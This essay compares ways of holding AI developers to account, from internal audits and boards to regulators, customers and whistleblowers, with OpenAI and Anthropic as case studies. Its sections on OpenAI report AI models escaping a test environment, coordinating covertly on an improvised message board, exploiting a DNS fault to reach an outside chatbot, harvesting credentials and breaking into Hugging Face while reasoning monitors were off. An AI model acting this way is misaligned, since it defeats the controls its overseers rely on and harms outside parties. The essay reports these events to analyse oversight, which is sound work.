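# Accountability mechanisms for AI developers: internal review, elections, stakeholder audits and government regulation compared

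## What it means to hold an AI developer to account

An AI developer is accountable when another party can demand an explanation of what the company did, question that explanation, judge it, and impose consequences. The company is called the actor, and the other party is called the forum. Scholars of public administration developed these terms to describe ministers and civil servants, and researchers have since applied them to companies that build chatbots, hiring software and driverless cars. A company's board, a regulator or a court can be a forum. It is less clear that a campaign group can be one, even if it can analyse data and publish its findings.

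Accountability once meant that subjects accounted to their king. In 1085 William I made England's property holders give a count of what they owned, and royal agents listed it all in the Domesday Books. Mark Bovens tells this story in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) to show how far the meaning has changed, since people now expect those in authority to account to them. Andrew Kun's *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) extends that expectation to AI and finds that it too often goes unmet. AI now helps decide who gets a bank loan or which shifts an emergency crew works, and the people affected have weak ways to question it, or none.

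### The parts of the definition

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can pose questions and pass judgment, and "the actor may face consequences".

The actor can be one person or a whole organisation. With organisations, a forum faces what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that no outsider can tell who made it. The release of an AI model involves data teams, testers, product managers and executives, some of whom will have left by the time anything goes wrong. A forum can blame the person at the top, every member, or each individual for their own share, but courts and regulators often hold the organisation itself to account so that they don't have to identify the individuals responsible. That is also the practical approach with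 AI companies. Kun sometimes treats the AI system as the actor, but this seems meant loosely, since software cannot lose its job or pay a fine and the company has to answer for it.

The forum must be a specific person or body, but it need not be the one that gave the actor its task. A court, for example, can try an official it did not hire. Similarly, a developer gets its money from investors and customers but may have to answer to a regulator that gave it none.

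The actor must also have a duty to account for its conduct. This duty can rest on law, custom, or a promise the actor made freely, as with a voluntary audit, but the actor cannot be free to give whatever account it likes, or none. A press release does not meet this requirement because the actor chooses whether to issue one and what it says, and no particular body has the right to question the actor about it. The forum must be able to object that the figures are incomplete, or that the conduct was wrong even if the figures are sound.

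Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" because "sanctions" sounds legal and punitive. It would leave out the ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies and often gets people redress, but in many countries cannot formally punish anyone. Consequences can be formal, such as fines or vetoes, or informal. Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism, lost her public standing and her career through publicity alone. A forum can also act through others, as when an audit office exposes waste, parliament puts pressure on the minister, and the minister puts pressure on the agency. This matters for outside groups that test AI products, because they have no power to fine anybody. To cover all these cases, "sanction" has to mean any consequence that a forum can impose or set in motion, from a bad report to an order to withdraw a product.

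Kun's illustration is Clause 61 of Magna Carta, the charter that English barons extracted from their king in 1215. The barons were to elect 25 of their number to see that the king kept his promises. If any four of the 25 learned that the king or his officials had broken one, those four would go to the king or his chief justice and "claim immediate redress". If they got none, the 25 could enforce the charter "with all their might", which Kun reads as military force. So the clause has an actor, an elected forum, a procedure for confronting the actor, and a sanction. But it provides for little discussion (Kun has to infer that the king might explain himself), and the sanction is so drastic that one can't imagine the barons using it over a small grievance, which means many breaches would go unpunished.

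### From the question to the repair

To compare accountability arrangements, Kun models the process as a Markov chain, a set of states with some probability of moving from each to the next. Suppose a lender's model turns down too many applicants from one district. Designing, deploying and maintaining that model all fall under the state Kun calls delegation. A regulator asks the developer to explain (request), and the developer hands over its test results (response). They argue about whether those were the right tests (debate). The regulator concludes that the model discriminates (judgment) and fines the company (sanction). Finally, the developer retrains the model (update).

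If the forum can't yet reach a judgment, it goes back for more debate or documents. According to Kun, writers on AI tend to leave out the debate, which is missing even from an audit of the hiring-software company pymetrics that he presents as a good example.

Kun admits that the update could sometimes count as part of the sanction. He separates them because punishment is only a tool for steering the developer toward better behaviour. With one combined state, it would be hard to describe a company that pays its fine and changes nothing, or one that repairs the product as soon as somebody asks an awkward question. Kun covers the second case by drawing arrows from request and debate straight to update. He cites Daniel Neyland's 2016 account of a video surveillance project, whose engineers worked through an ethics board's questions with their team between meetings.

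A chain of states doesn't specify the standard the forum applies. In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi identify seven features of any accountability relation: its context, the range of conduct it covers, the agent, the forum, the standard, the process, and the implications for the agent. In the lending case, the standard might be a discrimination statute or the developer's own definition of fairness, and the same model could pass one and fail the other. They also distinguish four goals that policymakers pursue: compliance with rules, reporting, oversight and enforcement. A regime can stress some of these and neglect others. For example, a law that requires developers to file reports, but leaves officials without the staff to read them, serves the goal of reporting but does very little for the other three.

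### Near neighbours

People use "accountability" for several other things that resemble it, most commonly transparency. A developer is being transparent when it publishes a long document on how it tested a new model. Bovens regards such openness as a prerequisite for accountability, but a reader who finds a gap in the document has no right to a reply.

A person can be morally responsible without answering to any forum. An engineer who knows she should have tested a chatbot on questions about self-harm is responsible for that failure even if nobody ever asks her about it. A party can also be held to account for harm that was not its fault. Novelli and colleagues point to strict liability, a legal rule that has this effect. A company that sells a robot under such a rule would have to answer for an injury that no one in the company could have prevented.

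Legal liability overlaps with accountability because a court is a forum that can require a developer to explain its conduct. But a developer can meet its liability without explaining anything, for example by settling a lawsuit over a defective product before handing over any documents.

Control is wider than accountability because it includes every way of directing what somebody does, before or after the fact. A government that bars the export of advanced chips limits what foreign developers can train, but it does not ask them to justify their conduct. Public consultation before a launch also falls outside the definition of accountability, because the developer is collecting advice on a planned product and has not yet done anything to answer for.

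### Does accountability need a sanction?

Kun writes that "if there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." In his view, understanding what a system did and why is not enough to offset the power of whoever runs it.

Staffan Lindberg's *Mapping accountability* (2013) also requires a sanction, but a much smaller one. His core concept has five conditions: an agent who must give an account, a domain that the account covers, a principal who receives it, the principal's right to demand information and justification, and the principal's right to punish the agent for failing to provide them. A right to punish the agent for the decision itself would give the principal more leverage, but it is optional. His example is again the ombudsman, who can typically go to court if an agency refuses to answer but cannot penalise the agency for what it did.

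Lindberg's and Kun's views are closer than Kun's slogan suggests, because Lindberg also counts penalties for refusing to respond. They differ when the actor cooperates. A law might let a regulator fine an AI developer for hiding its safety tests but give the regulator no power over what the developer releases. The developer could then hand over everything, including a test that went badly, explain that it judged the risk worth taking, and ship the product. This company is accountable on Lindberg's definition, but Kun could fairly question whether its users gained anything.

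They did gain something, because the regulator now knows about the bad test, and perhaps legislators, journalists and the developer's insurers do too. Since the developer usually knows far more about its product than anyone outside, a penalty for silence is more useful here than in an industry where outsiders can inspect the goods. But the penalty works only if someone who receives the information can act on it. Lindberg's minimum is a sensible test of whether accountability exists at all, and Kun's demand is closer to a test of whether it will change what the developer does.

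Lindberg also distinguishes accountability from other methods of limiting power, including "economic pressure" and "public shame". Read strictly, this would mean that a boycott or a damning newspaper story is not a form of accountability. Yet his own list of types includes "societal accountability", in which self-appointed groups and the media press decision-makers for explanations but have only weak control over them. The two passages are consistent if shame counts as accountability only when somebody has first demanded an explanation. This condition bears directly on whether customers can hold an AI developer to account.

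### Customers as a forum

LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and writer Greg Beato published *Superagency* in January 2025. Kun treats the book as the leading case for "permissionless innovation" in AI, the view that developers should not need anyone's approval before they release a product. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) presents the issue as a choice of legal default, ranging from permissionless innovation (a green light) to the precautionary principle (a red light).

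In the book's introduction, *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, Hoffman argues that nobody can foresee where a new technology will lead, so the future "isn't something that experts and regulators can meticulously design". Society has to discover it by using the technology. He also argues that prohibition requires coordination among rival companies and states, which is very hard to achieve, and that those who abstain leave development to people with other plans. He prefers "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing a product, watching what happens and correcting course. In AI News' *Why Reid Hoffman feels optimistic about our AI future* (2025), he adds that this process also produces safety. He gives the example of cars, which can go faster today partly because engineers developed better brakes, bumpers and airbags.

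Hoffman has large financial interests in AI, including a seat on Microsoft's board since 2017 and an early investment in OpenAI. He raises this himself and responds that his involvement has let him see the progress firsthand.

Hoffman and Beato draw on Nick Grossman's *Regulation, the Internet Way* (2015) for an alternative to requiring permission. Grossman noticed that platforms such as eBay and Uber let almost anyone start trading and then use data to police their conduct. Uber passengers and drivers rate each other, for example, and a bad record drives business away. Grossman proposed that governments do the same and grant "freedom to operate in exchange for access to data".

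Kun finds it "breathtaking" to apply the model to AI. In his reading, customers become the forum, and their only sanction is to stop buying. He compares this to a king telling the barons that they don't need Magna Carta and are welcome to leave England if he plunders too much. Such a forgiving arrangement does not suit a technology that could do grave harm quickly. Grossman at least conceded that the stakes are higher in transport, finance and healthcare, though he still favoured trying the model there.

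Customers fit the last two parts of Bovens's definition well, since they judge the developer and can penalize it by leaving, but they fit the other parts badly. They are millions of people who never meet, and the developer owes them no explanation beyond what consumer law or a contract requires. Bovens doubted that clients and interest groups are full forums, because they often have no clear body for the actor to report to and argue with. The person harmed is also often not the customer. When a screening program rejects a job applicant, the customer is the employer, who may be happy with the program.

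Even a large institutional customer can fail to get an explanation of how an algorithm works. The Houston Independent School District used a proprietary algorithm to rate its teachers and relied on the ratings when deciding on dismissals and merit pay. Kun recounts that neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software arrived at a rating. The teachers won in court about ten years after the district introduced the software.

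Market pressure works in some industries. Kun gives the example of networking equipment makers, who submit their products to an industry-funded laboratory at the University of New Hampshire because nobody will buy a WiFi hotspot that connects to some devices and not others. This seems to work because the buyer of a bad hotspot discovers the fault within minutes and suffers from it personally. Customers are likely to be a decent forum for an AI model that writes clumsy code, but they are a poor one for a model that discriminates or helps a stranger write malware.

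In fairness to Hoffman, he wants a good deal more than customer feedback. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), a public conversation held the week the book was released, he said that iterative deployment of cars "didn't mean no regulation". Governments eventually insisted on seatbelts over the industry's objections, and he thinks they were right to. He wants companies to be able to tell officials which bad outcomes they are trying to prevent and what they have done about them, and he wants governments to guard first against extreme dangers, such as terrorists or criminals taking down the power grid. Grossman's bargain also included opening the platforms' data to public auditing. Even the libertarian version of permissionless innovation, as Winter and Bullock describe it in *Radical Optionality*, leaves the government enforcing existing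 laws.

Kun's king is something of a caricature, at least of Hoffman's wider position. But the reply succeeds by bringing in regulators, auditors and courts to do what customers can't. The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. Hoffman would have officials respond to harms they can observe, and Kun's worry about speed and stakes applies fully to any harm that is too large or too hard to reverse for officials to wait for the first instance and learn from it.

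### Four forums and five questions

Kun names four other accountability mechanisms. A manager can review the work of the people who build an AI system. Citizens can vote. Stakeholder groups, organisations that speak for the people a product affects, can start audits of developers and publicise the results. Government regulators can audit a company and impose rules on it.

The entry on citizens differs from the others. Kun writes that citizens hold policymakers accountable for their AI policies. Voters cannot remove the head of an AI company. Bovens describes a chain of delegation in which voters judge representatives, representatives judge ministers, and ministers judge the officials under them. The developer stands at the far end of this chain. Each link in the middle is both a forum that judges the link below and an actor that answers to the link above. A regulator that is lenient with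 developers may therefore have to explain itself to a minister, and the minister to parliament.

Five questions bring out how these forums differ:

1. What can it see? The developer holds most of the evidence, and a forum that sees only the finished product will miss whatever the product does not reveal in use.
2. By whose standard does it judge? Lindberg argues that without some prior standard there can be no accountability, because nobody could tell acceptable conduct from unacceptable. A developer that writes its own standard has a head start.
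3. How independent is it? Novelli and colleagues hold that an agent accountable only to itself is not accountable at all. Payment and employment are milder forms of the same problem, and they make room for audit-washing, the use of an audit to look accountable without facing real questions.
4. What can it impose, or persuade someone else to impose?
5. How fast does it act? Ten years, in Houston, was long enough for a teacher's career to end.

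The expected sanction for a developer's misconduct is roughly the chance that a forum discovers it, times the chance that the forum then acts, times the severity of the sanction. The prospect of a sanction matters even if none is imposed because, as Bovens observes, many actors anticipate a forum's negative verdict and adjust their conduct beforehand.

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a developer would gain 10 million dollars by skipping a round of safety tests and releasing its model a month early. A regulator could fine it 200 million dollars, but has a 5 percent chance of finding out and, if it does, a 40 percent chance of acting. An outside group has a 30 percent chance of finding the same lapse and a 90 percent chance of then publishing it, which would cost the developer 20 million dollars in lost business.

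| Forum | Chance of finding | Chance of acting | Cost (million dollars) | Expected sanction (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator alone | 5% | 40% | 200 | 4.0 |
| Outside group alone | 30% | 90% | 20 | 5.4 |
| Regulator that reads the group's reports | about 31% | 40% | 200 | about 24.5 |

Neither forum alone outweighs the gain of 10 million, and the first two rows total only 9.4 million. Doubling the fine would raise the regulator's figure to 8 million, still less than the gain. The third row changes the result because it gives the regulator a second way to learn of the lapse. The group publishes with a probability of 27 percent (0.3 × 0.9). If the two forums search independently and the regulator reads what the group publishes, the regulator misses the lapse only when both ways fail, a probability of 0.95 × 0.73, or about 69 percent. Its chance of learning of the lapse therefore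 rises from 5 percent to about 31 percent.

Real companies consider more than this calculation, if they make it at all. A fine that would bankrupt the firm deters more than its expected value suggests, and one that would arrive after the responsible executive has left deters less. But the calculation does show why a large maximum fine alone is little evidence of how accountable a developer is, and why a group with no power to punish can affect the outcome more than doubling the fine would.

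## Review inside the company: managers, internal auditors and boards

The main attraction of internal review, examination by people inside the company, is that insiders are more likely to find out about problems, and sooner. In the invented case of the skipped safety tests, the regulator had a 5 percent chance of finding out, while an engineer on the team would have known the same afternoon. Kun mentions only the manager, but internal auditors and directors also review a company from within. The three differ in who appoints them, what they see and what they can stop.

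### Three forums in one company

A manager is appointed by a more senior manager and sees the team's work every day. She can hold back a launch, order more tests or take someone off the project. She is usually responsible for the schedule too, so a delay she orders counts against her own results.

An internal auditor is an employee who examines other teams' work and reports to someone above those teams' managers, ideally a board committee. Raji, Smart and colleagues note in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) that internal auditors in finance typically have unrestricted access to the company's information, people and records. The head of internal audit also decides how much evidence a conclusion needs. But an auditor who concludes that a product should not launch has to persuade someone else to stop the launch.

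Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, though at some AI companies a nonprofit or a trust elects some or all of them. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, so it has the legal power to stop almost anything. But most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information about the company. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board in 2022, later said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

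| Forum | Who appoints it | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | A more senior manager | The team's daily work | That team's work |
| Internal auditor | The chief executive or a board committee | Records and staff within the scope of the audit | Usually nothing directly |
| Board | Shareholders, a nonprofit or a trust | What executives report, and what directors think to ask for | A release, or the chief executive's career there |

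The people who know most can stop least, so internal review works only if bad news travels upward.

### An internal audit, step by step

Raji was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include Google, and her eight co-authors worked at Google. They wanted to catch harms before launch, when outside auditors usually can't examine the product. They also wanted to separate this work from ordinary quality assurance, because an AI system can pass every engineering test and still violate the company's own ethical principles, just as a power plant can produce electricity reliably and still pollute its surroundings.

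"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" proposes a framework for internal audits with five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. It illustrates the framework with an imaginary consultancy that has five AI principles and two clients. One client wants a tool to screen for child abuse. The other runs photo booths and wants the camera to take the picture when the customer smiles.

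During scoping, the product team gives the auditors its plan and a statement of the principles it means to follow. The auditors, who barely examine the software at this stage, write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of whom it could hurt and how badly. A mistake by the screening tool can break up a family or leave a child in danger, while the photo booth seems unlikely to do anything worse than annoy a customer.

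In the mapping stage, the auditors record who worked on the system and what each person contributed, and they interview the people closest to it. This partly addresses the problem of many hands, because it links decisions to the people who made them before anyone has left. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing the ways a product could fail and ranking them. They find that the photo booth could fail autistic customers whose expressions differ from those the model expects, and people from cultures with other norms about smiling.

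Next the auditors collect documents that the engineers should already have written. These include a datasheet on the training data and a model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups. If these are missing, the auditors write them or make the product team do so. For the photo booth, the datasheet shows that about 78 percent of the people in the training pictures are 45 or younger.

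The auditors do most of their testing only after this, starting with the failures they ranked as most serious. They try to fool the smile detector with difficult examples. They run the screening tool on varied profiles to see whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. They give each risk a rating that combines the failure's likelihood and severity.

In the reflection stage, auditors and engineers agree on a plan for repairs. The auditors write a summary report and keep a file detailed enough to reconstruct the key decisions later. The photo booth can go ahead once the team has, for example, retrained the model on more varied faces and made the smile trigger opt-in. The company may delay or cancel the screening tool.

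This covers most of Kun's chain, including the debate, but it is weaker on how to judge a system. Raji and colleagues do not settle who chooses which systems to audit, and they set no threshold for passing. If a model works less well for one group, the framework does not tell engineers how close to parity is close enough, though Raji and colleagues hope the field will develop an answer. The findings then go to the company's leadership, which decides what to do. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and they warn against audits that become "simply acts of reputation management".

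Two of the authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had left Google in disputes by February 2021. Gebru left in December 2020, after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later, Google dismissed Mitchell, who had led its ethical AI team with Gebru, citing breaches of its code of conduct. Neither dispute was about a product audit, but employees with unwelcome findings to report will notice what happened to their colleagues.

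### A release decision at OpenAI

Frontier developers now have to worry about dangers that the 2020 framework did not cover, such as a model breaking into other companies' computers during training, so review can't wait for the launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports.

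During research, OpenAI assumes that it cannot yet rely on a model to behave well. It trains the model without internet access, monitors everything the model produces, and sets teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. Risk rises sharply when staff start using the model, because it can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before staff get access, testers check whether the model tries to get round security restrictions. They also replay records of earlier coding sessions to see how it tends to behave. Public release requires further tests, including outside tests for the most capable models. OpenAI also re-examines the alerts its monitors raised during staff use.

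Staff use has already exposed at least one problem. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks, after monitoring revealed behaviour that the tests before internal release had missed. The company later restored limited access.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, checks these decisions. Under the current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the group recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. Like an auditor, the group advises and cannot veto, but it lacks an auditor's independence from management.

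OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a shorter document from May 2026, describes how the company accepts risk. OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable. If it judges the risk acceptable, it writes down why, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. This seems useful because it gives a later reviewer something definite to check.

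OpenAI hopes to go further and write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward. For now full safety cases are an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. A good safety case shifts the burden of proof from sceptics, who in an ordinary review have to find a fault, to the team, which has to show why the remaining faults are tolerable. It shifts very little of that burden if the people who want to continue the run also judge the argument.

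OpenAI's most visible use of its power to halt work came that same month. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a fault in the settings for DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and it added blocks in two independent layers. It also now has a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though this won't help much if people take two hours to decide to give the order.

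The pause resembled a sanction in that it had a consequence for the research teams, which lost about eleven days. It was also a repair, which Kun would call an update. Oddly, OpenAI both imposed the pause and was subject to it. The company decided when to stop, what counted as fixed, and when to start again.

### Do insiders have a reason to stop?

The argument for relying on internal review has four premises: insiders see more than anyone outside, they can act sooner, they can halt the work without asking a court, and they have a reason to do so because a disaster would hurt the company too. If all four were true, outside forums would mostly add delay.

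The September pause supports the premises about speed and power, but the events of the previous summer count against the premise about sight. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocates at two groups that consider OpenAI's restructuring a loss for the public, reconstructs the events from press reports and OpenAI's disclosures. From 12 May, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were passing messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team noticed this in May but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that read a model's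 written reasoning were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the break-in, and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

The insiders had most of the evidence for two months but did not put it together until the victim spoke up. Access is much less useful if nobody is assigned to interpret the evidence.

OpenAI did respond, with substantial delays to its own work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical" cyber capability. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development and not just at release. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training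 run. It also moved resources into safety work (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Many other jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that he saw a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The large training run resumed on 28 August.

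Companies can easily promise to stop if their work becomes dangerous, but these pauses are real evidence that a developer will sometimes accept delays while competing with others. However, OpenAI was itself in danger. The agents had gained administrator access to its systems and read hundreds of its stored credentials, so closing the hole also protected the company. By contrast, a hiring tool that turns away older applicants does its maker no harm until someone outside discovers the pattern and can prove it. Internal review is likely to work best when a danger threatens the company itself and worst when the harm falls on outsiders.

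The last premise therefore depends partly on other forums. The more a court or regulator can make a company pay for harm to strangers, the more reason its managers have to look for that harm early.

Commercial pressure can also reach the reviewers. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team during a reorganisation ahead of its stock-market listing. The team had tested whether models could aid a biological or cyber attack, and its members moved to other groups. The testing may well continue there, and a blog post about a newspaper report is thin evidence of motive. Still, the case illustrates how exposed internal reviewers are, since the management they review can dissolve their team.

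### The company can rewrite the standard

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that developers commonly commit to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before safeguards are in place. They also commonly set out procedures for updating their policies, which they can use to remove the commitment to halt.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Anthropic's reason was that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This is a respectable view about strategy, and Hoffman says much the same about abstaining, but it is awkward for accountability, because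 Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and a promise to pause is only useful when it is hard to keep. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, cited the decision in November 2026 when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if the wider risk landscape changes, provided that it announces the change and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. In May 2026 OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. For instance, it lacks the commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches the Critical level, and it says the company "may" seek outside input, where OpenAI had earlier committed to work with third parties.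 OpenAI replies in effect that it will keep using both frameworks and that the new one describes only the legal baseline. However, California can penalise the company for breaking the newer framework, so the stricter promises in the older one have weaker legal backing.

Insiders such as the advisory group, the general counsel or senior executives initiate changes to the newer framework. OpenAI's legal department runs the process, and the board committee receives material changes "for oversight", which is less than a right to refuse them. The company must publish those changes, with reasons, within 30 days, so outsiders can see them even though they can't block them.

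A company can also set a standard too late. OpenAI had intended to specify safeguards for Critical models before building one. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra as its first Critical model. It was choosing Astra's safeguards as it went along and, according to Not For Private Gain, had not yet updated the framework.

Kun cites research by Jakesch and colleagues (2022) in which AI practitioners had different ethical priorities from the general population. A company could therefore apply its own standard in good faith and still not use the one that the people affected would have chosen.

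### What happened when a board used its power

A board's strongest sanction against the managers who write these policies is dismissal, and OpenAI's board used it on 17 November 2023. The company was then controlled by a nonprofit board with no duty to make money for investors. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave the public no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him. Altman returned within five days, and Helen Toner and two other directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. The law firm WilmerHale later concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

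People often overstate this story a little by treating it as proof that boards can't control AI companies. The directors had the legal power, but they needed the support of staff and investors, and they never gave either group a persuasive explanation. Many employees also owned shares they were about to sell at a high price. A board that had documented and explained a specific safety failure might have fared better. But it might still have lost, and after 2023 any director would have to take that possibility seriously before voting.

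OpenAI has since given its board a more limited and more usable means of oversight, the Safety and Security Committee, which dates from May 2024 (OpenAI, 2025). Altman sat on the committee at first but left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the plan, and they used this position to bargain. Rob Bonta describes a year and a half of investigation and extensive negotiation in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). As Not For Private Gain set them out, the conditions include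 the following:

- On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safeguards, up to halting a release.
- Its chair cannot sit on the corporation's board but may observe that board's meetings.
- Within a year, at least one more director had to serve on the nonprofit's board alone.
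- The corporation must supply the nonprofit with staff and resources and publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.
- Leaders of both bodies must meet regularly with the attorney general's office.

The last two items matter more than they might seem to, because the board used to be the final level of review and now must also explain itself to a public official. Someone now has standing to question a board that neglects its oversight.

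The committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", that requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee has some real influence. But the company has not made public which models were delayed, for how long or why, so it is hard to tell whether the committee stopped something dangerous or just asked for a little more testing.

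The committee's members are also part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the failures that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit has the power to halt a release.

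The Foundation's independence from the company is a further difficulty. On 9 September 2026, it met the condition about a second separate director by appointing Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the company, two of the Foundation's 11 directors were then not also on the corporation's board. The other nine would have to overrule a board on which they sit. The Foundation also owns a large part of the company it oversees, an interest worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If the committee delays a major release, it may reduce the money the Foundation hopes to spend on curing diseases.

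Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its nonprofit structure. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Fortune, 2026). The jury did not rule on the substance of his complaint, so the trial did not resolve whether OpenAI had kept to its original mission. Musk said he would appeal, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Kolter and Taylor had to testify under oath, and much of what outsiders know about the committee's work comes from their testimony.

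### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic chose a different design. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust of five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who would gradually gain the right to elect a majority of its directors. This addresses the problem of a reviewer who gets richer when the product ships. But the trustees' main power is over who sits on the board. They do not approve models, and a trustee who disliked a particular release would have to work through directors who might not share the objection. OpenAI's committee can act on a single model but belongs to a foundation with an enormous stake in the outcome, so each company has fixed a weakness that the other has left open. (Christiano has seen both from the inside, since he was one of the trust's first trustees.)

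Shareholders can also override the trust. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of them can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic presented as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. The company's plans to list its shares make this clause more important, because a listing brings in owners who never agreed to the experiment and may think the trust lowers the share price. Scattered small investors would struggle to organise a supermajority, but a handful of large funds might manage it, depending on how many votes the founders and early backers keep. Anyone assessing the trust after a listing should therefore look at the voting rules before the trustees' credentials.

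### Whistleblowers

When managers, auditors and directors have all failed to act, an employee can still take the information outside the company. Something like this may have happened after the Hugging Face break-in. The public learned from Reuters, which relied on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had taken a week to notice the break-in.

Companies can make it expensive for employees to speak out about a failed review. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The people best placed to describe a failed review therefore stood to lose a large part of their savings if they did so. After the report, OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from the agreements.

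California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, protects some of these people. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior in the company, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and pass the reports to their officers and directors every quarter. The quarterly reports make the board somewhat less dependent on what executives choose to tell it.

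The act's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general law, which protects people who report violations of law but not those who report conduct that is dangerous but legal. The act also doesn't protect anyone who goes to a newspaper. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to people who report infringements of that act, does protect public disclosure in some circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to respond to an earlier report.

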